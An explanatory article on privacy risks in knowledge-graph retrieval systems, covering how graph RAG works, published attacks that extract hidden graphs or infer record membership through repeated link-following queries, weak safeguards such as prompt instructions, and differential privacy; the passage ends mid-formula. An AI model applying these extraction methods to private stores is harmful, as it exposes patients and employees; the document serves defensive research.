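# Privacy of knowledge graphs used by language models: what leaks through retrieval, and what differential privacy and encrypted computation cost

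## How does a language model use a knowledge graph, and who sees the data?

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities, such as people, drugs or firms, connected by named relations. Large language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a question, are trained on public text, which does not include a hospital's patient records or a company's staff records. An organisation that wants a model to answer questions about its own records has to supply the relevant ones with each question. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the store for records relevant to the question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write the answer. When the store is a knowledge graph, the technique is called graph RAG.

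The privacy problem arises because, to answer a question about a patient, the system has to retrieve her records, send them to a model that often runs on another company's servers, and then show an answer to whoever asked. Researchers have worked on two main kinds of protection. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what the answers can reveal, but makes them less accurate. Encrypted computation lets servers search data that they cannot read, and its main drawback is that it takes longer.

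### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph holds each fact as a triple, written as subject, relation, object. A very small hospital graph about a patient called Ana might hold five of them:

- Ana, treated by, Dr Lee
- Dr Lee, works in, oncology
- Ana, takes, tamoxifen
- tamoxifen, treats, breast cancer
- Ana, works at, Hillside School

Anyone who reads the two tamoxifen facts together will guess that Ana has breast cancer, even though no triple records it, and Dr Lee's department makes the guess firmer. Drug references list tamoxifen as a breast cancer treatment, so the sensitive conclusion comes from joining a private link to a public one. An operator (the organisation that owns the graph) who deleted every diagnosis would still have this problem. Ana's school is harmless on its own, but an outsider could use it to work out which Ana this is.

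### Where the graph comes from

An operator that already keeps structured records can convert them into a knowledge graph. *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (Thio, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. Its prototype, MediGRAF, turned tables of admissions, diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results into 5,973 points and 5,963 links, or about 600 of each per patient.

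An operator that holds letters, emails or reports can use a language model to build the graph from them. Microsoft's GraphRAG, described in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), cuts the documents into chunks and has a model pick out the entities and relations in each chunk and briefly describe them. The paper's example is a news item about NeoChip, a chipmaker that Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and whose shares have just begun trading. The model writes that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until NeoChip went public, though the news item only implies that the ownership ended then. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can produce relationships that the text does not explicitly state. A graph made from Ana's medical letters could therefore contain "Ana, has, breast cancer" even if no doctor wrote that explicitly.

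LightRAG (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a lighter system, also has a model extract the graph. It then merges identical entities from different chunks and writes a paragraph summarizing the relevant snippets for each one. Mentions of Ana scattered over forty letters end up in one profile. The model has to read every chunk, so whoever runs the model sees the entire collection before any user asks a question.

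Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call a graph with written descriptions a rich knowledge graph and one with only triples a plain knowledge graph. A description can contain much more than its triple. The description for "Ana, takes, tamoxifen" might include her operation in March and the side effects she complained of. Liu and colleagues study rich graphs because these contain everything a plain graph does, and so give an upper bound on what can leak. That is fair when both graphs come from the same documents, but plain graphs aren't necessarily safe, since the five plain triples about Ana already expose her.

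### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks which department is treating Ana, and for what illness.

The software first has to decide where in the graph to start, and it usually does so with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MediGRAF uses lists of 1,536 numbers. In the kind of search that Liu and colleagues describe, the software has an embedding for each entity's description, computes another for the question, and ranks the entities by cosine similarity. For two lists $A$ and $B$ this is

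$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

where the top multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

If embeddings had only two numbers, the question might be (3, 4), Ana (4, 3), tamoxifen (0, 5) and Hillside School (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so Ana scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, tamoxifen scores 20/25 = 0.8, and the school scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Software that keeps the two highest scores starts from Ana and tamoxifen. It selects tamoxifen even though the question never mentions the drug, because embeddings reflect meaning and the question is about treatment.

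The software then follows relations outward from these starting points. LightRAG goes one step, which reaches Dr Lee, tamoxifen and Hillside School from Ana, and breast cancer from tamoxifen. The oncology department is two steps from Ana, so the search misses it. A second step would reach it, but in a real hospital graph it would also reach every other patient of Dr Lee. Systems therefore have to limit the results, and a loose limit puts other patients' records into the material retrieved for a question about Ana.

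The software then turns this subgraph into text, for instance by writing out the triples one after another, so the facts leave the store in a form anyone can read. According to *FuseRAG* (2026), most graph RAG methods still convert subgraphs to text, which loses some of the graph's structure. LightRAG's text includes the names and descriptions of entities and relations, and excerpts from the original documents.

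Finally, the language model receives the question and this text, and writes something like "Ana is under the care of the oncology department, apparently for breast cancer." The user sees only that sentence, but the model received all five facts, including the name of Ana's employer, which was irrelevant to the question and was retrieved only because it is one link away from her.

Some systems retrieve facts differently. In MediGRAF, a language model translates the question into Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j, and the database returns exact matches. At the same time, the software searches the free-text notes by embedding. It joins both results into one block of text, which a larger model uses to write the answer. Thio and colleagues found that the larger model sometimes could not trace a sentence of its answer back to the record it came from. An operator trying to find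 out whose records an answer had disclosed would have the same difficulty.

GraphRAG was originally designed to answer questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. It groups closely linked entities into communities and has a model summarize each one in advance. When a question arrives, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and scores it from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The software discards answers that score 0, and the model combines the rest into a final answer. The search has no starting entity, so a single question sends the model summaries that together cover the whole graph.

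### What the links are good for

Ordinary RAG fetches the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system asked how A is connected to D tends to return passages directly about A or D and miss B and C, which join them. For example, it may fail to connect Ana to breast cancer, because a letter about Ana need not name the disease and a drug reference doesn't mention her. Clinical work can require such connections. In an example from *CuraView* (2026), a system for catching errors in medical text, checking one line about a patient's medication means relating it to allergies, records of stopped drugs and laboratory results, which are all in separate tables.

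The evidence that graphs help is decent but narrow. MediGRAF retrieved all the relevant records for factual questions, and experts gave its answers to complex ones 4.25 out of 5 on average. But the test used 141 question-and-answer pairs about ten patients, too few to tell us much about error rates across a hospital. Guo and colleagues compared LightRAG with chunk-based systems on four collections of documents, and on the largest, a legal one, the chunk-based systems won only about 20% of the comparisons. A language model judged the answers on qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity, and Edge and colleagues used a similar judge for GraphRAG. An answer can be broad and still get a fact wrong, so the LightRAG and GraphRAG results support using graphs to survey a collection more than to look up what Ana takes.

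The ability to connect facts makes a knowledge graph useful, but it also creates a privacy risk. A system that can connect Ana to breast cancer through tamoxifen for her doctor can do the same for anyone else who can query it.

### F1 and recall at k

Experiments on accuracy and on leakage both lean on a score called F1. Suppose someone tries to rebuild Ana's five triples from the system's answers and writes down four, of which three are correct. Precision is the share of what they wrote that is true, 3 out of 4 or 75%. Recall is the share of the truth that they found, 3 out of 5 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

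$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 75 \times 60}{75 + 60} \approx 66.7$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. Someone who wrote down only one of five correct triples would have 100% precision and 20% recall, for an F1 of 33.3 rather than the ordinary average of 60. A high F1 is good when it measures answers to legitimate questions but bad when it measures how much of a hidden graph an outsider has rebuilt.

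Recall at k measures only the search step. Comparing a question with every embedding in a large store is slow, so many systems use an approximate index, which skips most of the comparisons and sometimes misses a close match. MediGRAF uses one called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). If a fast search returns four of the five records that an exact search would have found, recall at 5 is 80%. The score is the same whether the missing record is Hillside School, which the answer about Ana's treatment doesn't need, or tamoxifen, without which the answer may fail.

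### Who sees what

Four parties have a part in such a system, and they see very different things.

| Party | Role | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| User | asks the questions | their own questions and the answers |
| Operator | owns the graph | everything in it |
| Host | runs the servers that store and search the graph | the stored graph, the questions, and which records each search touches |
| Model provider | runs the language model | each question and the subgraph retrieved for it, as text; also the source documents, if its model built the graph |

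One company may have several of these roles. Differential privacy mainly protects against the user, who can ask many questions and combine the answers. Encrypted search protects against the host.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, is a documented deployment that handles sensitive data at scale. It draws on Microsoft Graph, which holds an organisation's emails, chats, documents and meetings, and the relationships between its users, their activities and its data. Microsoft Graph is broader than a store of triples, but the data takes the same path. According to Microsoft, Copilot looks up content related to the user's request, adds it to the prompt and sends the prompt to a language model. The customer company is the operator, and Microsoft is the host.

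Permissions are the main safeguard against users seeing data they shouldn't. Copilot only draws on data that the person asking could already open, so a clerk can't use it to read the chief executive's mail. Any graph RAG system over private records should have at least this protection. Permissions are weaker against inference. A hospital receptionist may well have permission to see appointments and the staff directory, and so may open both "Ana, treated by, Dr Lee" and "Dr Lee, works in, oncology". An assistant that joins the two tells the receptionist that Ana is probably an oncology patient, which is not in either record.

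Customers are most likely to lose track of the model provider. By default, Copilot uses OpenAI's models on servers that Microsoft operates, so Microsoft is both the host and the model provider. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a subprocessor, meaning a firm that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. When Copilot uses Claude, the data travels from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Since June 2026 some requests can also go to servers that OpenAI operates (Berry, 2026, *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s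 Risk Profile*). Administrators can switch either company off.

A setting in the product may determine which company receives an organisation's records when someone asks a question. Contracts govern what that company may do with the records, and Anthropic's terms as a subprocessor prohibit training on customer data, but the model still has to process the records as readable text.

An operator can also take on some of these roles itself. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options. Most commonly, the documents, index and model all sit in one cloud, where the provider may see both the questions and the retrieved records. Some systems search on a local device and send only the retrieved text to a cloud model. This removes the outside host, but the model provider can still see the text it receives. Running the model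 locally too removes the need for an outside model provider, but the model must be smaller, so it generally knows less and reasons less well, and the device limits the size of the index.

Even then, a user can extract a good deal of the graph by asking many questions. Liu and colleagues assume a user who can only send questions and read the answers, with no access to the graph, the source documents or the model's internals.

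## What can a user extract from a hidden graph by asking questions?

Liu and colleagues let a user of this kind ask 250 questions and measured what came back. They built their graphs from two collections of real text containing private information, emails from the energy company Enron and written conversations between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic. They sampled 5,000 documents from each. GraphRAG turned the conversations into 12,283 entities and 28,046 relations, and the emails into 16,029 entities and 32,889 relations.

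They ran the same tests on GraphRAG, LightRAG and ordinary RAG over documents, each with three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. In the targeted runs, they asked for particular information, such as phone numbers in the emails or records about a named disease. In the untargeted runs, they tried to extract as much of the store as possible. Later studies have kept this division, and *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) uses it to classify them.

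### What a single answer gives away

The main measure is the share of the retrieved material that reaches the user. For each question, Liu and colleagues calculated the percentage of retrieved entities that appeared in the answer, then averaged the percentages over the 250 questions. If a question about Ana retrieves ten entities and the answer names seven, the entity leakage for that question is 70%. They did the same for relations. The table shows the range across the three models in the targeted runs.

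| System | Emails: entities | Emails: relations | Medical: entities | Medical: relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document RAG | 7.1–10.2% | 2.8–6.3% | 22.9–23.9% | 12.6–14.4% |
| LightRAG | 49.7–60.8% | 43.6–60.2% | 26.1–40.6% | 28.4–33.5% |
| GraphRAG | 51.6–73.6% | 41.3–74.0% | 39.8–68.6% | 34.1–72.3% |

GraphRAG leaked the most on the emails with Qwen-Turbo, revealing 73.6% of the retrieved entities and 74.0% of the retrieved relations, compared with 10.2% and 6.3% for document RAG. The gap was narrower on the medical conversations, where LightRAG with GPT-4o-mini leaked 26.1% of the entities, compared with 23.9% for document RAG.

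Part of the gap comes from what the two systems store. Document RAG stores passages, so its model has to work out the entities and relations, whereas a graph system gives its model a list of facts that it can easily copy. The difference still matters to an operator, because a list of facts is easier for an outsider to search and join with other data than passages are.

These percentages come from deliberate attempts to extract the graph. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of phrasing the requests, using GraphRAG with Qwen-Turbo. In the targeted runs, the two plainer versions extracted less than 2% of the retrieved entities on either collection, while the version they designed for graphs extracted 68.6% on the medical conversations and 73.6% on the emails. In the untargeted runs, the plainer versions extracted 13% to 33%. A user who isn't looking for the graph will therefore probably not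 uncover a large part of it, but a single user who is looking can.

The amount leaked also depends on the model, but an operator can't rely on model choice for protection. In the untargeted runs on the medical conversations, GraphRAG leaked 72.8% of the retrieved entities with Qwen-Turbo and only 20.9% with GPT-4o-mini, using the same graph. In the targeted runs on that graph, the figure for GPT-4o-mini was 61.8%.

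Liu and colleagues also counted the personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, that they extracted from the emails. They got 46 to 53 from document RAG, 156 to 184 from LightRAG and 542 to 727 from GraphRAG. In one of their examples, the model that built the graph had turned the signature at the foot of an email into a relation linking an employee to his mobile number, with a description that repeated the number. A search could now directly find a fact that had been one line in a long email. Liu and colleagues think this is probably why graphs did so much worse on the emails.

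On the medical conversations, the count of targeted items was similar for all three systems, at 186 to 215, but these counts deserve little weight. By the paper's definition, an item counts only if the answer repeats at least 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from the retrieved text. Document RAG scored exactly 207 with each of the three models, yet the same table shows it never repeated a passage of that length. For GraphRAG with Qwen-Turbo, the paper reports a count of 201 in one place and 109 in another, although the settings and the leakage percentages are the same.

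### Do graphs leak less of the original text?

Liu and colleagues' results support their conclusion that graph RAG leaks more facts than document RAG, but not their conclusion that it leaks less of the original documents. In the targeted runs, document RAG repeated no source passage of 20 tokens or more, with any model, on either collection. In the six untargeted runs, it repeated 121 passages in one run, one passage in another, and none in the other four. Document RAG therefore leaked almost no source text for a graph to reduce, and in some runs the graph systems leaked more. With Qwen-Turbo on the medical conversations, LightRAG repeated 298 source passages in the targeted run and GraphRAG repeated 238 in the untargeted one.

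Document RAG probably scored near zero because the questions asked for entities and relations rather than the text of the documents. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which carefully designed questions made document RAG return stored text word for word. An experiment to find out whether graphs protect the original text would have to put such questions to both kinds of system.

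The graph systems repeated up to 5,906 different excerpts in one run, but nearly all of that text came from descriptions that a language model had written while building the graph. If such a description mentions a patient's illness, the paraphrasing does not protect the patient.

### From one answer to the whole graph

The 73.6% leakage rate covers only what the software retrieved. Liu and colleagues separately measured how much of the whole graph leaked. For GraphRAG on the medical conversations, the targeted questions had revealed around 5% of all entities after 50 questions and just over 27% after 250.

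The 27% is consistent with the leakage per question. GraphRAG retrieved 4,827 entities over the 250 questions, which is 39% of the 12,283 in the graph if few were repeats. The answers named 68.6% of the retrieved entities, and 68.6% of 39% is 27%.

A system with a lower leakage rate can still leak more if it retrieves more. In these experiments LightRAG took the 60 best matches for each question and GraphRAG took 10, so LightRAG retrieved 13,974 entities over its 250 medical questions. With Qwen-Turbo it leaked 40.6% of them, or about 5,700, while GraphRAG leaked about 3,300. Many of LightRAG's entities must be repeats, since it also retrieved more relations than its graph contains, so the share of the graph that it revealed remains unclear. Liu and colleagues also varied how much GraphRAG retrieved. Raising the limits from 5 to 15 entities and relations increased the share of retrieved entities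 that leaked from 61.3% to 73.1%, so the amount leaked grew faster than the amount retrieved.

The curve was still rising at 250 questions. Liu and colleagues warned that someone who chose questions with little overlap could extract the entire graph, and two studies in 2026 tried to do so.

### Why following links works

In a graph, every answer names entities to ask about next, so an outsider can follow the connections instead of asking unrelated questions, which would return some records repeatedly and never reach others. In the example of the five facts about Ana, an outsider might start by asking about the oncology department. The answer mentions Dr Lee. A question about Dr Lee brings up Ana, a question about Ana brings up tamoxifen and Hillside School, and a question about tamoxifen brings up breast cancer. These four questions reveal all five facts, even to an outsider who didn't know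 beforehand that Ana existed. The outsider can also tell roughly how much work is left by listing the entities that answers have mentioned but no question has covered.

In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on LightRAG and on Think-on-Graph, a system in which a language model explores the graph one step at a time. They used MIMIC-IV, the hospital database behind MediGRAF, and Freebase, a public store of general facts about people, places and films. They split both into smaller connected graphs, with each MIMIC-IV graph centred on a patient. They tested each system on each dataset with three language models. Across these twelve combinations, they recovered between 89% and 96% of the entities, and more than 90% in ten of the twelve. The largest structure shared by the rebuilt and original graphs covered 87% to 97% of the original. When they targeted a chosen entity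 and its details in the hospital data, they reached F1 scores between 87 and 92.

Gu and colleagues also compared three orders of exploration with the same number of questions. Searching in layers, which covers every neighbour of an entity before anything further away, recovered more than following one chain as far as it goes, and a random walk recovered the least. Their explanation is that most knowledge graphs have several routes to the same entity. A search in layers that misses tamoxifen in the answer about Ana will probably find it again through another patient. Following a single chain is more fragile because if the model hallucinates a drug that Ana doesn't take, every later question along that chain is wasted. A random walk spends many of its questions on entities it has already visited.

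Think-on-Graph leaked a few percentage points less than LightRAG in most of the whole-graph tests. Gu and colleagues attribute this to Think-on-Graph working in steps and condensing what it finds, so that each answer exposes a smaller part of the graph. When they targeted a single entity, however, Think-on-Graph leaked slightly more than LightRAG with all three models.

Yang and colleagues used a fixed number of questions, 1,000 in their main experiments. Their software, AGEA, keeps a record of the graph it has rebuilt so far. It alternates between broad questions, which turn up new areas, and questions about entities it has already found. A language model then removes doubtful finds. They tested AGEA on graphs built from clinical guidelines and agricultural texts. Against LightRAG, it recovered 96.4% of the entities and 95.9% of the relations in the clinical graph, and 88.1% and 87.1% in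 the agricultural one. Against GraphRAG, it recovered 87.1% and 80.2% in the clinical graph, and 84.7% and 84.1% in the agricultural one. Yang and colleagues report these results as "up to 90%" in the published abstract.

Tests with parts of AGEA switched off give the best available measure of how much the links contribute. With broad questions alone, AGEA recovered 23.8% of the entities and 10.7% of the relations in GraphRAG's clinical graph. With only questions about entities it had already found, it recovered 84.0% of the entities and 75.4% of the relations, nearly as much as the full method. But about half of the entities it recorded this way were wrong (precision was 50.8%, against 87.1% for the full method), because an invented entity leads to further questions about things that don't exist.

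A rebuilt graph's usefulness to an outsider depends partly on its precision, the share of its relations that are real. Of the relations AGEA extracted from LightRAG's clinical graph, 98% were real (F1 of 96.9), compared with 61% from GraphRAG's (F1 of 69.4). The two systems build different graphs from the same documents, so these results don't settle which is safer. A relation such as "Ana, takes, tamoxifen" in a graph rebuilt from GraphRAG would be real about six times in ten, and an outsider would have no easy way to tell which ones were. These errors lower the copy's commercial value but do little to protect Ana, since a false diagnosis in circulation can hurt her too.

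### How far the recovery rates carry over

The highest rates come from small graphs and a great many questions per entity. All the figures in the next table are for GraphRAG.

| Study and source text | Entities in graph | Questions | Questions per 100 entities | Entities recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, medical conversations | 12,283 | 250 | 2 | 27% |
| Yang and colleagues, clinical guidelines | 1,415 | 250 | 18 | 62% |
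| Yang and colleagues, clinical guidelines | 1,415 | 1,000 | 71 | 87% |
| Yang and colleagues, agriculture | 1,705 | 1,000 | 59 | 85% |
| Yang and colleagues, twenty novels | 8,259 | 2,000 | 24 | 61% |

The limit of 1,000 questions, which Yang and colleagues describe as strict, is generous for a graph of 1,415 entities. Later questions also reveal fewer new entities. On the clinical guidelines, the first 250 questions revealed about 880 entities and the next 750 added only about 350. If an outsider needed 71 questions per 100 entities, a graph of a million entities would take about 700,000 questions. The operator would have ample opportunity to notice, and a cap on questions per user would stop the outsider long before the end. Differential privacy gives that kind of cap a precise meaning.

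Gu and colleagues also recovered a smaller share of entities from larger graphs. On the hospital data they recovered 92.3% of the entities in graphs of 100 to 500 entities and 63.9% in graphs of more than 5,000. On Freebase the rate fell from 91.3% to 62.6%. Only 6.6% of the hospital graphs were in the largest group, and the headline rates for LightRAG on the hospital data (92.9% to 96.3%) exceed even the rate for the smallest group. The headline rates therefore describe small graphs, unless the size comparison used a weaker set-up. The MediGRAF graph covers only ten patients, but its 5,973 points would put it in the largest group.

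Recovery falls as graphs grow, partly because large graphs have hubs, which are entities with many links. If Dr Lee has four hundred patients, her list of relations may be longer than the search will return or the model can read at once, and the patients who don't fit never appear in an answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In their tests, recovery peaked at 92.4% when entities averaged about 5 links and fell to 67.3% when they averaged 20. Errors also build up because each question starts from earlier answers.

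One patient's record may be small enough for an attacker to extract most of it. MediGRAF held about 600 points per patient, and Gu and colleagues recovered about nine tenths of graphs in that size range. Their test system held little beyond that amount of data, whereas in a hospital-wide graph the search would have to separate her records from everyone else's, which should lower the rate. Even so, a large graph protects the operator's investment much better than it protects any single person in it.

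Several other features of these experiments make leakage look worse than it would be in a careful deployment. The test user's questions could reach the whole graph, with none of the per-person permissions that Microsoft 365 Copilot applies. Yang and colleagues say they left out monitoring, question rewriting and answer filtering, any of which might have interfered with the extraction. In the Freebase tests, the language models had probably seen many of the facts in training. Gu and colleagues treat this as a source of errors, but the models could also have supplied some correct entities from training that the graph did not leak.

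In other ways, the studies understate how much can leak. Yang and colleagues counted entities and relations but not the descriptions attached to them, where most of the private detail is. Their texts were public and contained no personal records. An outsider who already knows something about the people in the graph, as a colleague or relative would, has better starting points than the software had. All three studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may refuse more often, or they may return longer and more accurate lists, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

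### Checking whether a record is in the store

An outsider who already has a copy of a document may only want to know whether a particular store contains it. Finding this out is called membership inference. If the store belongs to a cancer clinic, learning that it contains Ana's referral letter effectively reveals that she is a patient there.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, did this with five questions per document. Their outsider has the candidate document, sends ordinary-looking questions about its contents, and sees only the answers. A separate language tool then checks whether each answer contains a statement that the document supports, and whether the system replied that it didn't know. The score for a document is

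$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - d_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $e_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ contains a supported statement and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is 1 if the system said that it didn't know. Suppose four of the five answers contain facts from Ana's letter and the fifth is an admission of ignorance. The score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, which points to the letter being in the store. A score near −1 points the other way.

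Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with four language models on three public collections of scientific and medical texts. From each collection they took 1,000 documents that were in the store and 1,000 that weren't. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen stored document scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991 depending on the model and the collection. It fell to about 0.5 when they switched retrieval off, so the signal came from the stored documents and not from hints in the questions.

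AUC can be high even for a method that raises many false alarms, so Nguyen and colleagues also measured the share of stored documents it caught when it wrongly flagged only 1% of absent ones. This ranged from about 31% to 90.6%. How confident an outsider can be in an alarm depends on how likely they thought a match was beforehand. Suppose someone tests a thousand letters, of which ten are in the store. Even at the best rate, they would get about nine correct alarms and ten false ones. But if they already think it as likely as not that Ana is a patient at the clinic, an alarm at the same rate makes it about 99% likely. The method therefore works better for confirming a suspicion than for searching through many documents. Nguyen and colleagues put the cost at about 0.02 cents per document with one of their models.

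Other results suggest that the outsider's level of access makes a large difference. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares the system's confidence in a record with its confidence in a slightly altered copy, which is much lower if the original is in the store. The method reached an AUC of 0.974 when the outsider could see the model's output probabilities and already had part of the store. On MaxKB, a real platform for building RAG systems, its success rate was at most 74%. When Nguyen and colleagues reran the method with access only to the text of the answers, its AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 and was lowest with the smallest model.

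Nguyen and colleagues did not test a commercial system, and both studies used stores of documents rather than knowledge graphs. The equivalent question for a graph is whether it contains a particular person or relation. The link-following experiments partly answer this, since a rebuilt graph with 96% of the entities and few false ones is also a nearly complete list of who is in the store.

### Safeguards that carry no guarantee

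The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction telling the model not to reveal private or raw data. Liu and colleagues wrote five such instructions and added one at random to each question. Leakage of entities and relations fell slightly, and the number of personal details extracted from the emails hardly changed. Gu and colleagues also found such instructions weak against link-following. In membership inference tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an instruction lowered AUC from 0.989 to 0.984 on one collection, while AUC rose slightly on the other two. An instruction is only more text in the model's input, and a determined user can circumvent it.

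Operators can also set a similarity threshold, so that the software discards any record whose embedding is not close enough to the question's. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, a threshold of 0.9 would keep Ana, at 0.96, and drop tamoxifen, at 0.8. That would make it harder for anyone, including her doctor, to learn what Ana has. On the medical conversations, raising the threshold reduced what Liu and colleagues could extract. But at a threshold of 0.8, GraphRAG retrieved almost nothing for most questions, so the model was answering without the private data the system was built to supply.

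Liu and colleagues also report a severe loss of answer quality at high thresholds, but their evidence is thin. They compared answers to 100 medical questions with reference answers using ROUGE, a score for overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 1. All the plotted scores lie between roughly 0.02 and 0.03, and scores this low can't show much about how useful the answers are at any threshold. A better argument against a threshold of 0.8 is that the search returned almost nothing.

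A third approach summarizes the retrieved text so that the answering model never sees it in full. Liu and colleagues tried two versions, one that picks out the relevant sentences unchanged and one that rewrites them. Both reduced leakage in the untargeted runs, and rewriting reduced it more, because a summary leaves out whatever is unrelated to the question. In the targeted runs neither version protected the details the outsider wanted, and leakage of related entities and relations could even rise. If the question is what Ana is being treated for, a good summary drops Hillside School and keeps tamoxifen, whether her doctor or an acquaintance is asking.

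When Gu and colleagues cut the limit on answer length from 200 to 100 tokens, they recovered noticeably less, especially from large graphs with hubs, because fewer of an entity's neighbours fitted into each answer. The lower limit had less effect on small graphs, whose facts fit into short answers. It also cuts off answers that legitimate users need in full, such as when a doctor asks for all of a patient's medications.

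An operator can also try to detect suspicious questions. Nguyen and colleagues tested two detectors on their own membership questions. GPT-4, asked to judge each question, caught about 6% of them on two of the collections and 26% on the third, and wrongly flagged 3% to 15% of ordinary questions. Mirabel, which looks for questions unusually close to a single stored document, caught 45% to 99% but also flagged 52% to 88% of ordinary questions. People with an honest interest in one document also ask questions close to it. For graphs, Gu and colleagues suggest watching for sequences of questions that move from neighbour to neighbour, though they did not test this. Such a detector would face the same problem, since a doctor who asks about a patient, then her drugs, then their side effects is also following links.

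## What does differential privacy promise about a graph?

Instructions, thresholds and filters can make a hidden graph harder to extract, but unlike differential privacy, they don't limit what a persistent user can learn. A differentially private system adds randomness to its output, so that any given output would have been almost as likely if one protected piece of the data had been missing. An outsider who sees the output therefore learns little about whether that piece is there.

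More precisely, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one protected unit. For now, the unit is a single relation, so $D$ is the hospital's graph with "Ana, treated by, Dr Lee" in it and $D'$ is the same graph without it. If δ = 0, the probability of any output from $D$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability from $D'$. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

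The δ allows for rare failures, which can be serious. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced with a final version in March 2025) describes a procedure that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's full record. This procedure satisfies the definition whenever δ is larger than $1/n$, so an operator has to set δ far below that. A common choice, 0.00001, would be too large for a hospital group with a million patients, because a system that published each record with that probability would satisfy the definition and expose about ten people.

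### One relation, answered with noise

Suppose the graph has a direct relation between Ana and the oncology department, and a user asks whether it exists. The software gives the true answer with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite answer otherwise. If Ana is linked to oncology, the chance of a "yes" is $p$. If she isn't, it is $1-p$. The ratio of the two is exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the method meets the definition with δ = 0.

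An observer's belief after seeing an answer depends on what they believed before. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds that Ana is linked to oncology by $e^{\varepsilon}$. An acquaintance who thought there was a 1% chance started with odds of 1 to 99. A "yes" raises those odds to 2.7 to 99 at ε = 1, a probability of about 2.7%, and to 148 to 99 at ε = 5, a probability of about 60%.

| ε | Chance that the answer is true | Belief after a "yes", starting from 1% | Belief after a "yes", starting from 50% |
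|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% | 99.3% |

Near and Darais report a current consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values up to 20, and experiments have shown that values at the upper end of that range do not always protect people in practice.

The noise affects Ana's doctor as much as it affects the acquaintance. At ε = 1, more than a quarter of the answers are wrong, and no method can do better. If a system is right with probability $p$ whether or not the relation exists, the definition requires $p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$, so the formula above gives the maximum value of $p$. Differential privacy works much better for questions about many people at once, because one relation hardly changes the answer. But users of a graph RAG system often ask about one person, such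 as what Ana is being treated for. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because the ε values of separate answers add up.

### How much noise, and where it goes

The noise that a question needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that the exact answer can change between neighbouring datasets. For a question $f$,

$$\Delta = \max_{D, D' \text{ neighbours}} \|f(D) - f(D')\|$$

For a count of patients linked to oncology, adding or removing one relation changes the answer by at most 1, so Δ = 1.

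The Gaussian mechanism adds a random number from a bell curve to the exact answer:

$$M(D) = f(D) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma^2 \ge \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\Delta^2$$

*ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) uses this version to protect similarity scores. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and Δ = 1, the standard deviation σ is about 4.9. If 130 patients have a link to oncology, the published number will usually be within 10 of 130, which is accurate enough for planning a ward.

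The same formula works much less well for a search. If a system publishes the cosine similarity between a question and every stored record, replacing one record could move its score from −1 to 1, so Δ = 2 and σ is about 9.9. The scores only run from −1 to 1, so noise of that size would hide the difference between Ana at 0.96 and Hillside School at 0.

Some questions call for a choice from a list, and adding a number to a drug's name makes no sense. The exponential mechanism picks an option at random and favours the better ones. Each option $y$ gets a score $u(D,y)$, and the software selects it with probability

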